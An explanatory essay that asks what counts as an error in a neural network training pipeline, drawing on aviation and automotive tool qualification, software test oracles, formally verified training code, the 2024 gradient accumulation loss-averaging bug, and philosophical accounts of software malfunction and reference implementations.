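# What counts as an error in a neural network training pipeline when no one can specify the correct weights

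## What tool qualification means by an error, and what a training run produces

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights, and only slightly on instructions that a programmer wrote. A training pipeline, rather than a person, finds the weights by adjusting them many thousands of times. The pipeline consists of the data processing, code, settings, libraries and hardware that turn data and an initial model into trained weights. Like any software, it can go wrong, for example when a programmer divides by the wrong number or a processor multiplies incorrectly. Engineers who build aircraft and cars have procedures for deciding whether they can trust a software tool that might make such errors. Those procedures start from the output the tool should have produced, but nobody can specify that output for a training pipeline.

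An error is a difference between what the pipeline did and a stated reference point, so anyone who claims that a training run went wrong needs a reference point to compare it with. A fault is a defect in code, settings, data or hardware that can cause an error. A fault may cause no error in a given run, for example when it is in code that the run never executes.

### One training step

Take a network that continues text, the kind behind chatbots. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The network takes a sequence of these numbers and computes, at each position, a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The text already exists, so the token that really came next is on hand, and the loss measures how little probability the network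 gave it. In symbols,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where θ stands for all the weights, x_i is the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of log 50,000, about 10.8. One that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of about 1.4.

Next the pipeline computes the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed put. An algorithm called backpropagation gets all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the network, by the chain rule. The optimizer then moves the weights. In its plainest form the update is

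θ ← θ − η g,

with g the gradient and η the learning rate, a small number that somebody picks in advance. Many large runs use an optimizer called Adam or a descendant of it. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move. A run repeats this step on fresh text, often hundreds of thousands of times, and every so often writes the weights and the optimizer's running averages to disk as a checkpoint. The last checkpoint, or whichever one the developers like best, is the product.

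In large runs, the batch, meaning the text for one step, rarely fits into a processor's memory, so the pipeline cuts it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and combines the results before the optimizer updates the weights. In theory, the combined gradient equals the gradient of the whole batch if the code weights the pieces correctly. The model can also be too large for one processor, so engineers may split individual weight matrices between processors or give each processor some of the layers. They may also put a copy of the model on each of many processors and average the copies' gradients. The largest runs combine these methods.

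The random seed, the number that starts the pipeline's random-number generator, determines the initial weights, the order of the data and any randomness inside the network, so a run with a different seed ends at different weights. Even with the same seed, two runs may differ slightly because processors round their sums and do not always add numbers in the same order.

### Tool qualification in aviation

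Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a guidance document that the aviation bodies RTCA and EUROCAE finished in 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A companion document, DO-330, covers software tools. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives DO-178C's definition of tool qualification as the process of obtaining certification credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". A tool needs qualification when it removes, shortens or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output.

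How strict the qualification process must be depends on what an error in the tool could do. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) sets out the three criteria. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could fail to detect an error, when engineers also use its results to justify dropping or reducing another process. Criterion 3 covers the remaining tools that could fail to detect an error within their intended use. The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL, from 1 (strictest) to 5. In a table from Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, a criterion 1 tool needs TQL-1 for level A software and TQL-4 for level D. A criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4 at levels A and B and TQL-5 below them, and a criterion 3 tool needs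 TQL-5 throughout. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5. At TQL-5, the assessor treats the tool as a black box and needs no record of how its makers developed it.

A training pipeline that produces weights for use on an aircraft would seem to fall under criterion 1, because the weights are part of the airborne software. The closest existing tool is the automatic code generator, which turns a design model, such as a control diagram, into source code. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, calls it the main and perhaps the only example of a criterion 1 tool, and describes how such a tool is qualified. The team that will use the tool writes tool operational requirements, which state what the software project needs from it. The tool's developer refines these into more detailed tool requirements, which contain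 every rule for translating an input file into source code. Reviewers check that the rules are correct, and tests check that the tool applies them. The user then checks the installed tool against the operational requirements in the environment where it will be used.

All this gives confidence only in the translation. As Pothon puts it, "What is in the model is in the code". If the design model contains a mistake, a perfect generator will reproduce it without making an error of its own.

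In the later paper, Pothon lists code generator problems that do not affect safety. The tool may crash and produce nothing, or produce code that the compiler rejects. It may get a comment or a naming convention wrong, or create data that the program never uses. He says a tool error affects safety only when it makes the output fail to comply with the tool's input and no later step catches the discrepancy.

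That test is hard to apply to a training pipeline. The input is text, code and settings, and nobody has written rules for deciding whether a set of weights complies with a body of text. At TQL-1, the tool requirements would have to contain such rules. A defender of the method could have the requirements describe the procedure instead, so that the weights are correct whenever the pipeline carried out the prescribed updates. A reviewer could not then confirm correctness by reading the output, which is possible with generated source code.

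The reliance on stated requirements goes beyond tools. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and observed that it places "foundational reliance" on system requirements. The rest of the argument depends on someone having correctly stated what the software is for.

### Tool confidence in cars

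ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in part 8, clause 11, and grades them differently. For each use of a tool, an engineer makes two judgements. The first, tool impact (TI), is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. The engineer selects TI1 if there is an argument that it could not, and TI2 otherwise. The second, tool error detection (TD), is whether the surrounding process would prevent or catch the wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* defines TD1 as high confidence that it would, TD2 as medium confidence, and TD3 as every other case.

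TI and TD together determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as itemis' *Tool qualification* sets out. TI1 gives TCL1 regardless of detection. With TI2, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. Despite the name, a higher TCL means that the engineer has more to do to establish confidence in the tool. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the engineer can choose from four methods: a record of past use, an assessment of how the maker developed the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development of the tool to a safety standard.

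Guo (2022), writing for a chip maker in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, applied this scheme to machine learning. Guo assigned medium confidence to detecting a code generator's errors, because faulty code would very likely not compile. For a tool that trains a network to tell traffic lights from other objects, Guo judged it "almost impossible" to establish whether the network is correct, either by examining it or by verifying how it works in an application, and therefore chose TD3. The impact is TI2 because the network goes into the car. Together, these two ratings make the tool TCL3.

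Guo rates the training tool TD3 when there are 500 images for training and 500 for testing, but TD1 when there are many more of both, which removes the need for qualification. This is hard to reconcile with the traffic-light example. More test images make a poor network easier to spot, but they do not show whether the tool malfunctioned or the data were insufficient. A tool might also malfunction and still produce a network that passes. The extra training images may improve the network, but it is unclear how they would help anyone detect a fault in the tool.

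ISO 26262, as reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the "true, specified, or theoretically correct value". This definition is hard to apply to a network's weights, which have no true value in the way a temperature does and which nobody has specified. A theoretically correct value does exist for some simple models. In ordinary linear regression with enough independent data, exactly one setting of the coefficients minimises the squared error, and a textbook formula gives it. But a large network has many settings with the same loss, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The definition works much better within a single training step, where the product of two matrices has a theoretically correct value, and so does the gradient, given the weights and the batch.

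In 2024 the car industry gained a document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the tools developers use to build AI models, and one subclause concerns principles for training and evaluating models from data. According to Tudoor's *Tool management for compliance functional safety SOTIF AI and cybersecurity standards*, the aim is to keep such tools from introducing unacceptable safety risks, and clause 11 of ISO 26262 part 8 is a suitable way to qualify them. If Tudoor is right, a training tool would still be assessed by tool impact and error detection, and the difficulty Guo ran into would remain.

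### The contrast with a compiler

A tool's output can vary and still be checked for errors. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Two compilers rarely produce the same binary from the same source, and one compiler will produce different binaries at different optimisation settings. Where the source multiplies a whole number by eight, one binary may contain a multiplication and another a shift by three binary places, and both are correct. The definition of the C language, for example, specifies a program's observable behaviour, such as what it prints and writes to files, but not which instructions produce that behaviour. If a program should print the sum of 2 and 3 and the binary prints 6, the binary is wrong, and anyone with a copy of the definition can show it.

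The language definition explicitly leaves some behavior open. C, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so two correct binaries can behave differently at that point. The definition still determines what would make a binary wrong before anyone compiles anything, even though checking a real binary against it can be very hard, since no general procedure decides whether two programs behave alike. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that aviation projects do not usually qualify their compilers, because tests of the finished software cover the compiler's output.

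Some of the variation in trained weights is harmless in the same way. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 factorial such orderings.

However, two runs with different seeds generally produce networks that not only order their units differently but also give different answers to some inputs. Developers accept both networks. There is no language definition that specifies where their answers may differ, and no one could use a document to show that a third set of weights, with the same loss on the same test data, is wrong.

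### Programs without an oracle

Software testers faced this problem long before neural networks grew large. They call any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct an oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that testers routinely assume they have an oracle and often do not. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if checking the output would take a tester an extraordinary amount of time. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find answers that nobody had. Others produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker also discussed testers who misunderstand what a program should do and so compare its output with the wrong answer.

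A training pipeline looks like a program written to find an unknown answer, and it also produces too much output to check. Anyone who had the right weights would not need to train, and a large model has billions of weights, hardly any of which means anything on its own. Once somebody fixes the seed, the data and their order, and the initial weights, the equations determine a single right answer in exact arithmetic. But the only known way to find it is to carry out the computation, which takes as much work as another training run and happens on hardware that rounds. This is Weyuker's second condition, in which an oracle exists in principle but no tester can use it in practice.

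For such programs she looked for substitutes. One is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification. The tester runs both on the same input, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The tester can also run the program on simplified inputs whose answers are easy to work out, though it may fail only on the harder ones. If neither is practical, the tester can check whether the output is plausible, since people can often tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, something went wrong if the weights contain NaN ("not a number"), the value that a processor returns for an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero.

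Aviation has its own form of the pseudo-oracle. Pothon describes two code generators built from the same operational requirements. One produces the official source code and the other the "expected" code. A checker then compares the two, using a plain difference check if they are in the same language and an equivalence test if they are not. The comparison is useful only if the two tools are unlikely to make the same error. Demonstrating this requires that the tools share no code components, such as libraries, and even a common programming language may disqualify them, because both would then rely on one compiler or interpreter. Two training pipelines built on the same library, such as PyTorch, would fail this requirement. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, cite a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson for another weakness, that several implementations of the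 same system can contain the same errors.

Marijan and Gotlieb extend Weyuker's argument to machine learning, arguing that nobody can specify a learned system's output in advance. By output they mostly mean the trained model's answers rather than its weights. Labelled data can often serve as a kind of oracle for those answers. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, takes this view but warns that the data do not always represent the problem correctly. If a photograph shows a bucket of oranges and the label reads "bucket", a network that answers "oranges" counts as mistaken. Seca also points out that a learning algorithm can be free of bugs and still produce a model that deviates from the desired behaviour. An algorithm with bugs can also produce a model that behaves as desired, so checking the answers is not enough to determine whether the pipeline is correct.

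### Five candidate reference points

When practitioners say that a training run went wrong, they may be comparing it with any of five standards. The first is the intended algorithm, the training procedure as its designers stated it in equations, a paper or a written recipe. The second is a reference implementation, a trusted program whose results the pipeline has to match. The third is a set of invariants, properties that must hold in every correct run, whatever weights result. The fourth is the expected loss curve, the path that the loss should follow when plotted against training steps or data seen, which engineers often use to judge a run in progress. The fifth is the behaviour that developers wanted from the trained model.

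## Errors as departures from the intended algorithm

People specify how a training pipeline should find the weights without knowing in advance what the weights should be. A paper gives the loss and the update rule, and a recipe adds the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. If that description is the reference point, an error is any step inconsistent with it. For example, if the rule is θ ← θ − ηg and the code adds ηg instead of subtracting it, the code is wrong whatever weights it produces. An engineer can show this without training a second model or running a benchmark.

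Comparing a run with its intended algorithm also distinguishes errors from disappointing results. A network can perform badly because its data are noisy, its design suits the task poorly or its training converged to a poor solution. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, point out that these causes are so common that developers often assume one of them is responsible, which can let implementation errors persist indefinitely.

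### Certigrad and later verified training code

Selsam and colleagues specified mathematically what their training code should compute and proved that it did. They worked in Lean, a programming language in which a person can also state theorems about a program and have a machine check the proofs. Their introductory example is the softplus function, log(1 + e^x), whose derivative is e^x/(1 + e^x). Suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + e^x) for the derivative. To prove the program correct, the programmer must show that 1/(1 + e^x) equals e^x/(1 + e^x), which is false for every x except zero. The proof fails at this equation, which shows the programmer the correct derivative.

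The full system, Certigrad, computes gradients for networks in which some operations draw random numbers. The loss of such a network is an average over the draws, so a single pass gives only an estimate of its gradient. The main theorem is

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)],

where g is the network, θ its weights, X the values that one random pass produces, bprop the gradient that the program computes, and E the average over the random draws. One estimate may be far off, but the average of all possible estimates is exactly the gradient of the loss.

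The theorem assumes that every node in the network has its own identifier and that each node contributing to the loss holds a single number. Certain operations must be differentiable for every random draw. The integrals behind the averages must exist, and exchanging them with the gradient must be valid. Selsam and colleagues did not start with this list. They added conditions when they could not complete the proof, or when they repaired axioms that they had deliberately left too loose, so the work exposed errors in the specification as well as in the program. The program had two errors, both in a short routine that stores intermediate results for reuse.

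Certigrad's theorem is about real numbers, which a processor cannot store exactly. To run the system, Selsam and colleagues replaced them with floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and used Eigen, a fast library they had not verified, for the matrix operations. They concede that using floating-point numbers "technically invalidates the specification" and that the theorem now depends on Eigen's operations matching the ones they reasoned about. They treat rounding error as separate from the errors they set out to eliminate. When they trained the same model on images of handwritten digits in Certigrad and in TensorFlow, an established training library, the loss fell at the same rate in both, but each pass through the data took 7% longer in Certigrad.

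The theorem covers only the gradients, while the test also used Adam to turn them into updates. The theorem also doesn't rule out gradient estimates that are correct on average but vary so much that training makes no progress.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) covers other parts of the pipeline, providing data loaders, optimizers and complete training loops in Lean. Its central theorem on training, again in real arithmetic, is that backpropagation gives the exact derivative of any network whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. The proof does not cover the fast GPU routines, called kernels. Where engineers have only tested that a kernel agrees with its definition, TorchLean records the agreement as an assumption. TorchLean also defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit inside Lean, which makes it possible to prove results about rounding but is very slow to run.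 One stage of refining a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds this way, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

Verified code can also be added to an ordinary pipeline one part at a time. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), the proof assistant Isabelle generates code for a loss function and its derivative, which PyTorch calls during training. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, have a language model write kernels and prove in Lean that they match a high-level specification. Their proofs concern floating-point values, so they avoid Certigrad's idealisation, but they depend on an explicit list of other assumptions.

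In all of this work, someone had to decide what the right computation was before anyone could prove anything about it. In ordinary training code, people can go years without making that decision, even about a single division.

### Two ways to average a loss

A supervised token is one that counts towards the loss. Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length, does not count, and when developers train a chatbot on sample conversations, they often exclude the user's words too. The number of supervised tokens therefore varies between micro-batches.

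Suppose one training step consists of two micro-batches. Micro-batch A has 10 supervised tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and micro-batch B has 90 with a mean loss of 1.0. Averaging the two means gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5, while averaging over all 100 tokens gives (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0)/100 = 1.1.

| Method | Loss | Weight of a token in A | Weight of a token in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two means | 1.5 | 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 | 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180 |
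| Average over all tokens | 1.1 | 1/100 | 1/100 |

Under the first method, a token in A weighs nine times as much as a token in B. The gradient uses the same weights, so the 10 tokens in A supply half of the total weight instead of a tenth. The methods give the same result when every micro-batch has the same number of supervised tokens.

Many libraries used the first method for gradient accumulation, in which one processor handles a step's micro-batches in turn. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the averaging was "plain wrong". The reply was that the loss is usually a mean over the samples in a batch, and that averaging over accumulation steps is the natural extension. That is true of a task such as image classification, where each sample has one label and the micro-batches are equally large, but not when the samples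 are texts of different lengths.

Unsloth, which makes a library for adapting language models, reports in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) that a researcher first noticed the problem in 2021 and that Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth reproduced it by training with 16 sequences per step, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The more micro-batches there were, the higher the reported loss. Other researchers had already tried accumulating gradients in a more precise number format and seen the same gap, which was evidence against the popular explanation that rounding errors built up during accumulation. When Unsloth removed the division by the token count, the loss curves coincided, which showed that the division was the cause.

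Unsloth also compared the trained weights with those from a run with unsplit batches. The weights differed by 0.0196 to 0.0286, depending on how many pieces each batch was split into, and Unsloth estimated that rounding accounted for 0.0068 of the difference.

The faulty method can overstate or understate the loss. Unsloth's proof that it always gives a higher loss assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which makes the loss per token higher in shorter sequences. If the mean losses in the example are swapped, so that A has 1.0 and B has 2.0, the faulty method still gives 1.5, but the average over tokens is 1.9.

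Unsloth published its fix on 15 October. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explained how the fault had arisen in the company's Transformers library. Each model in the library had a default loss function that returned a mean over the tokens it received. The Trainer, the part of the library that runs the training loop, called this function once per micro-batch, without the token count for the whole step. Hugging Face's engineers now wanted to add up the loss over all the micro-batches in a step, then divide by the total number of non-padding tokens in them. The core of the change was two lines of code, but the engineers had to apply it to many models and make the Trainer count the tokens in advance.

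### What "minimize the mean loss" leaves open

Both companies called the old behaviour a bug, and they had an objective reason. Gradient accumulation is meant to give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) states the shared assumption that four micro-batches of 8 should be exactly equivalent to one batch of 32.

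In a Hacker News discussion of Unsloth's post, also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter disagreed and called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because it weighted every example equally, while the fix weighted every token equally. Another replied that this was hardly a matter of choice, because minimizing the corrected loss maximizes the probability of the training text, while the old loss raises some tokens' probabilities to arbitrary powers.

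"Minimize the mean loss" is compatible with both readings because it does not specify what the mean is over. The designers of some training methods chose equal weight per example. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has a model write several answers to one question and trains it to favor those that score above the group's average. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF* gives the method's gradient as a mean over the tokens within each answer, followed by a mean over the answers. This arithmetic was a bug in Transformers, but it is GRPO's stated objective. With answers of 10 and 90 tokens, a token in the short answer carries nine times the weight of a token in the long one, before the scores are applied.

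Still, the defence on Hacker News fails even by its own standard, because the old code gave equal weight to micro-batches, and to examples only when each micro-batch contained exactly one. When a micro-batch contained two texts of different lengths, the longer one counted for more. A developer who doubled the micro-batch size because a new processor had more memory would have changed the objective without knowing it. So the old code computed neither the average over tokens nor, in general, the average over examples. Even when the intention is ambiguous, we can judge whether code is wrong if every interpretation that anyone would defend gives the same answer.

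The fix also leaves the ambiguity in place, because it makes tokens count equally only within a step. Each step divides by its own token count, so if one step has 100 supervised tokens and the next has 1,000, each token in the first step has ten times as much influence on the weights under the plain update rule. Anyone who meant every token in the training data to count equally would have to call the corrected code wrong too.

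The token count also needed further work. The October 2024 rule referred to non-padding tokens, but the Trainer now counts prediction targets when it trains a model to continue text, according to *Gradient accumulation*, a page in Hugging Face's current documentation. A sequence of 10 tokens has 9 targets because there is nothing before the first token from which to predict it. According to the same page, a custom loss function has to accept the token count as an input. Otherwise, the Trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps, as it used to.

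Papers can just as easily omit other details. Many networks use the function max(0, x), which has no derivative at zero, so the code has to choose a value to use as the gradient there. Another common function, GELU, has an exact form and a faster approximation. Han (2024), in *Low Level Technicals of LLMs*, discusses two programs that load the same weights of Gemma, a family of Google models, but produce different outputs because each uses a different form. The weights suit whichever form Google trained them with, so for someone continuing the training, the exact form could be the departure from the intended algorithm.

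Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish statement specifications, which describe what a task should accomplish, from solution specifications, which describe how to check the result. The equation x³ − x = 0 serves as both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it. For a training run, the recipe is a statement specification, but there is no comparable way to check the weights. Someone who defines errors as departures from the intended algorithm therefore has only a statement specification, usually written in a mixture of English and equations. Stoica and colleagues add that most specifications outside formal languages are ambiguous to some degree. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no generally agreed meaning of the word that stands up to scrutiny.

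### Code as its own specification

The code can't serve as the statement of what the developers meant, even though, unlike a paper, it has to settle every detail before it can run. If a program's specification is whatever the program does, then every program is correct, and the version that computes 1.5 is as correct as the version that computes 1.1.

Code can serve as a specification for other code. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) checks GPU kernels that a language model wrote to replace slower PyTorch programs, using the PyTorch program as the specification. The system extracts the intended computation from that program and tries to prove that the new kernel does the same. On the first level of the KernelBench benchmark, it established that 74% of the kernels were free of certain memory and timing faults, and that 14% were equivalent to the original. A kernel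 that adds the wrong numbers would fail the equivalence proof, but one that averages two micro-batch means would pass if the PyTorch program does the same. George and colleagues make a similar choice when they treat the network definition as "the semantic ground truth". Using the code as the specification allows for errors in the compilers, kernels and processors that carry it out, but not in the code itself.

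The text of a program does not by itself determine what the program computes. The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner argues in *Programming languages as technical artifacts* that strings of symbols do not determine when a program is correct until someone gives the language's constructs a meaning. In training code, much of that meaning comes from libraries. In October 2024, for example, an unchanged script that called the Transformers Trainer with its default loss could compute a different loss after a library upgrade. Anyone who treats the script as the specification therefore has to include the version of every library it calls.

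Turner also explains why neither code nor equations have authority of their own. In *Computational Intention*, he gives a logical definition of the greatest common divisor and observes that it only describes a relationship between numbers. It becomes a specification when some agent takes it to govern a program, so that a mismatch means the program is wrong. On this account, somebody has to decide that "the code is the specification." KernelBench's designers made that decision for their PyTorch programs. In an ordinary training pipeline, it may be unclear who has made it, or whether anyone has.

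More than one algorithm may also count as the intended one. Buda and Primiero argue that users have their own requirements, which can compete with a program's logical specification. In 2024, for example, users of Hugging Face's Trainer expected it to reproduce a full batch. Hugging Face accepted that it should, but described the problem as mostly a default that users ought to change themselves. If the users' expectation defines the intended algorithm, the library contained an error from the start, whereas if the library's design defines it, users made the error by leaving the default in place.

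### Whether software can malfunction

Some philosophers would say that the Trainer never malfunctioned. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, say that an artefact dysfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and misfunctions when it does what it should but also has unintended and undesirable effects. They argue that a program, considered as a design rather than a running copy, may misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. A kettle with a sound design can still fail because a part breaks, but a program considered this way is its design, so when it does the wrong thing the fault is in the design. The Trainer carried out every division in its code, and on this view any error was made by its designers.

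Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, defines miscomputation more narrowly. A programmer's mistake cannot make a computing mechanism miscompute if the mechanism works correctly as a physical device. Only a physical failure, such as a processor returning a wrong product, would count. This standard is clear, but it would exclude nearly everything that engineers call a bug in training code.

Dewhurst was replying to a broader scheme in Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013), which classifies errors by the level at which they enter and counts malfunction in the usual sense as only one type. A conceptual mistake can enter in the statement of the system's purpose, in the algorithm or in the program text, and the physical execution can also fail. The scheme suits training pipelines because it lets us ask at which level an error occurred instead of whether one occurred. If Hugging Face's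 developers had meant to average over tokens from the beginning, the mistake was in the implementation. If nobody had considered texts of unequal length, it was in the specification, and the code correctly implemented a bad instruction. The two lines of code needed the same repair in either case, but in the second case every other program written from the same instruction would need it too.

De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the claim that every software failure is either a hardware fault or a design error is untenable given how people now make software. In their view, programs have become too complex for any technique to locate every fault, and so many people help create and run them that performance may vary in undesirable ways without either cause.

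Some errors in training pipelines are hard to attribute to a particular designer. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training code before long runs. It reports 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 27 of them caused by libraries that the frameworks depend on rather than by the frameworks' own code. Other teams release those libraries on their own schedules, and the version that a framework uses can lack support for a new model or a fix that already exists elsewhere. A defender of Floridi and colleagues could answer that whoever selected the versions designed the combination. Both sides need an account of what the software was supposed to do before they can argue about who is to blame.

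### Writing the intention down first

The natural response to these difficulties is to write a document before the run, separate from the code, that describes the intended algorithm in enough detail to show where the code departs from it. In Turner's terms, this gives the document authority over the program. The order matters because a developer who writes the rule after seeing the result can always choose one that the code satisfies, or one that it violates.

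Wen and colleagues do this for the loss. One of their written rules is that the loss is the mean over all supervised tokens in a step, across every micro-batch and every processor that shares the step. Another is that the recipe's optimizer settings define each update. The check recomputes the loss and the update in high precision from the scores and gradients that the framework produced. Where the permitted tolerance might hide a fault, the check also inserts that fault into a copy of its input and passes only if it detects the inserted fault. Given micro-batches A and B, such a check would compute 1.1 and reject 1.5, so the reply succeeds completely for this one fault. The check could also catch an optimizer that departed from its equations, but whether the departure did any harm would remain open.

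Checking code against a written rule works less well when the rule depends on a term that something else has to define. For GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models Wen and colleagues tested, one framework's code for selecting supervised tokens left out the token that ends a reply, so the model received no training in when to stop. A mean over the selected tokens would still have satisfied the rule that the loss is the mean over supervised tokens. Wen and colleagues detected the omission because they had a second rule, that the loss must cover the text the model generates, and because the model's official release included a template for formatting conversations. Every term in the first rule needs support of this kind, and nobody knows beforehand which term will need it.

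Two parts of a written intention can also conflict. In another test by Wen and colleagues, the optimizer stored the weights in a 16-bit format to save memory and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Most updates were too small to register in that format, and 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values. Wen and colleagues count this as a lost update, and the update equation supports that reading. But the number format was also part of the recipe, and the format requires tiny changes to be rounded away. The recipe included both an update and a format that could not hold it, with no rule for which took priority.

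A pipeline that correctly follows a clear, consistent rule has made no error, even if the rule was a bad choice. For example, a team might specify an average over tokens when an average over examples would have served its users better, but a pipeline that computes the average over tokens is still correct. Aviation treats code generators the same way, and does not fault them for reproducing a mistake in the design model. Proving that a program follows its rules does not show that the rules are good, though the proof can reveal some bad ones, as it did with the conditions missing from Certigrad.

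Where the document doesn't cover a case, a defender of the intended algorithm should concede that the specification is unfinished and that there is no error yet. Finishing it is easy for Hugging Face's divisor, because the missing rule takes one sentence, but harder for a new network design, where the details that decide correctness run to thousands of lines. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They normally compare a framework's layers with the model's own published implementation in Hugging Face's library, but this model had none at the versions they tested. They compared the framework with itself under different settings and recorded the results, but gave no verdict because both sides of that comparison share the code in question.

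## Errors as departures from a reference implementation

A written description of a training method can omit details that a program must specify, such as the divisor of an average. Engineers therefore often use a second program, called a reference implementation, in place of a complete specification. In its simplest form, the reference is slow and easy to read. It describes a training step as if one processor with unlimited memory carried it out, so a reader can check it line by line against the equations. The program that trains the real model is fast and complicated because it splits the same work among many processors. On this view, the fast program makes an error when it computes a different result from the reference after starting from the same weights, data and settings.

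Engineers can define an error as a difference between the fast training program and a slow reference implementation. This avoids judging the fast program against itself, which would be circular. The reference also specifies details that nobody thought to write down. Engineers can compare the two programs at any intermediate result, and the first mismatch shows roughly where the fault lies.

A one-processor program also avoids many of the bugs that a distributed one can have. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) searched the commit logs and issue reports of three distributed training systems for bugs specific to parallel execution and found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler.

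Wen and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in the training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When several processors share a layer's weight matrices, each computes part of a sum, and an operation called an all-reduce adds the parts and gives every processor the total. If two processors hold 3 and 4, both hold 7 afterwards. A second all-reduce would add the two totals and leave both with 14. The training code ran a second all-reduce on the gradient of the query-normalization weights, which rescale numbers inside attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Eight processors shared the layer, so these weights received eight times their gradient. A fault like this affects only some of the weights, so the loss still falls. A one-processor program needs no all-reduce, so comparing its gradient with the eight-processor gradient would reveal the factor of eight.

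### Proving that a parallel plan matches

The simple program cannot run a very large model, because the model does not fit on one processor. Running both programs on a smaller model can miss faults that appear only at full scale, and rounding would make the results differ slightly even if both programs were correct. Lu and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing two plans instead of two runs.

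A plan is a graph of one complete training step. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each edge is a tensor, an array of numbers that one operation produces and another uses. The logical plan f describes the step on one device, and the parallel plan g describes it on many. Lu and colleagues' system, TrainVerify, takes f as the ground truth and tries to prove that g(x) = f(x) for every input x.

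TrainVerify first obtains the logical and parallel plans from nnScaler, a training framework that automatically splits models between processors. A model's code usually defines only the forward computation, so TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the optimizer and measurements such as the size of the gradient. It then replaces the numbers in both plans with symbols that can stand for any real number. Each tensor in the logical plan has a lineage, a record of how its pieces in the parallel plan should fit together. The pieces may be copies of the whole tensor, parts to place side by side, or partial results to add. Finally, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic statements can be true together, looks for an input for which the pieces do not combine into the original tensor. TrainVerify reports any such input the solver finds as a counterexample.

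Suppose four processors each hold a partial gradient. Processors 0 and 1 work on one half of the batch, and processors 2 and 3, which hold r₂ and r₃, work on the other. The lineage requires processors 2 and 3 both to end up with r₂ + r₃. If the code omits the all-reduce, processor 2 still has only r₂, which is wrong for almost every input. If the code runs the all-reduce over all four processors, the total includes gradients from the other half of the batch. The solver can refute both plans without training anything.

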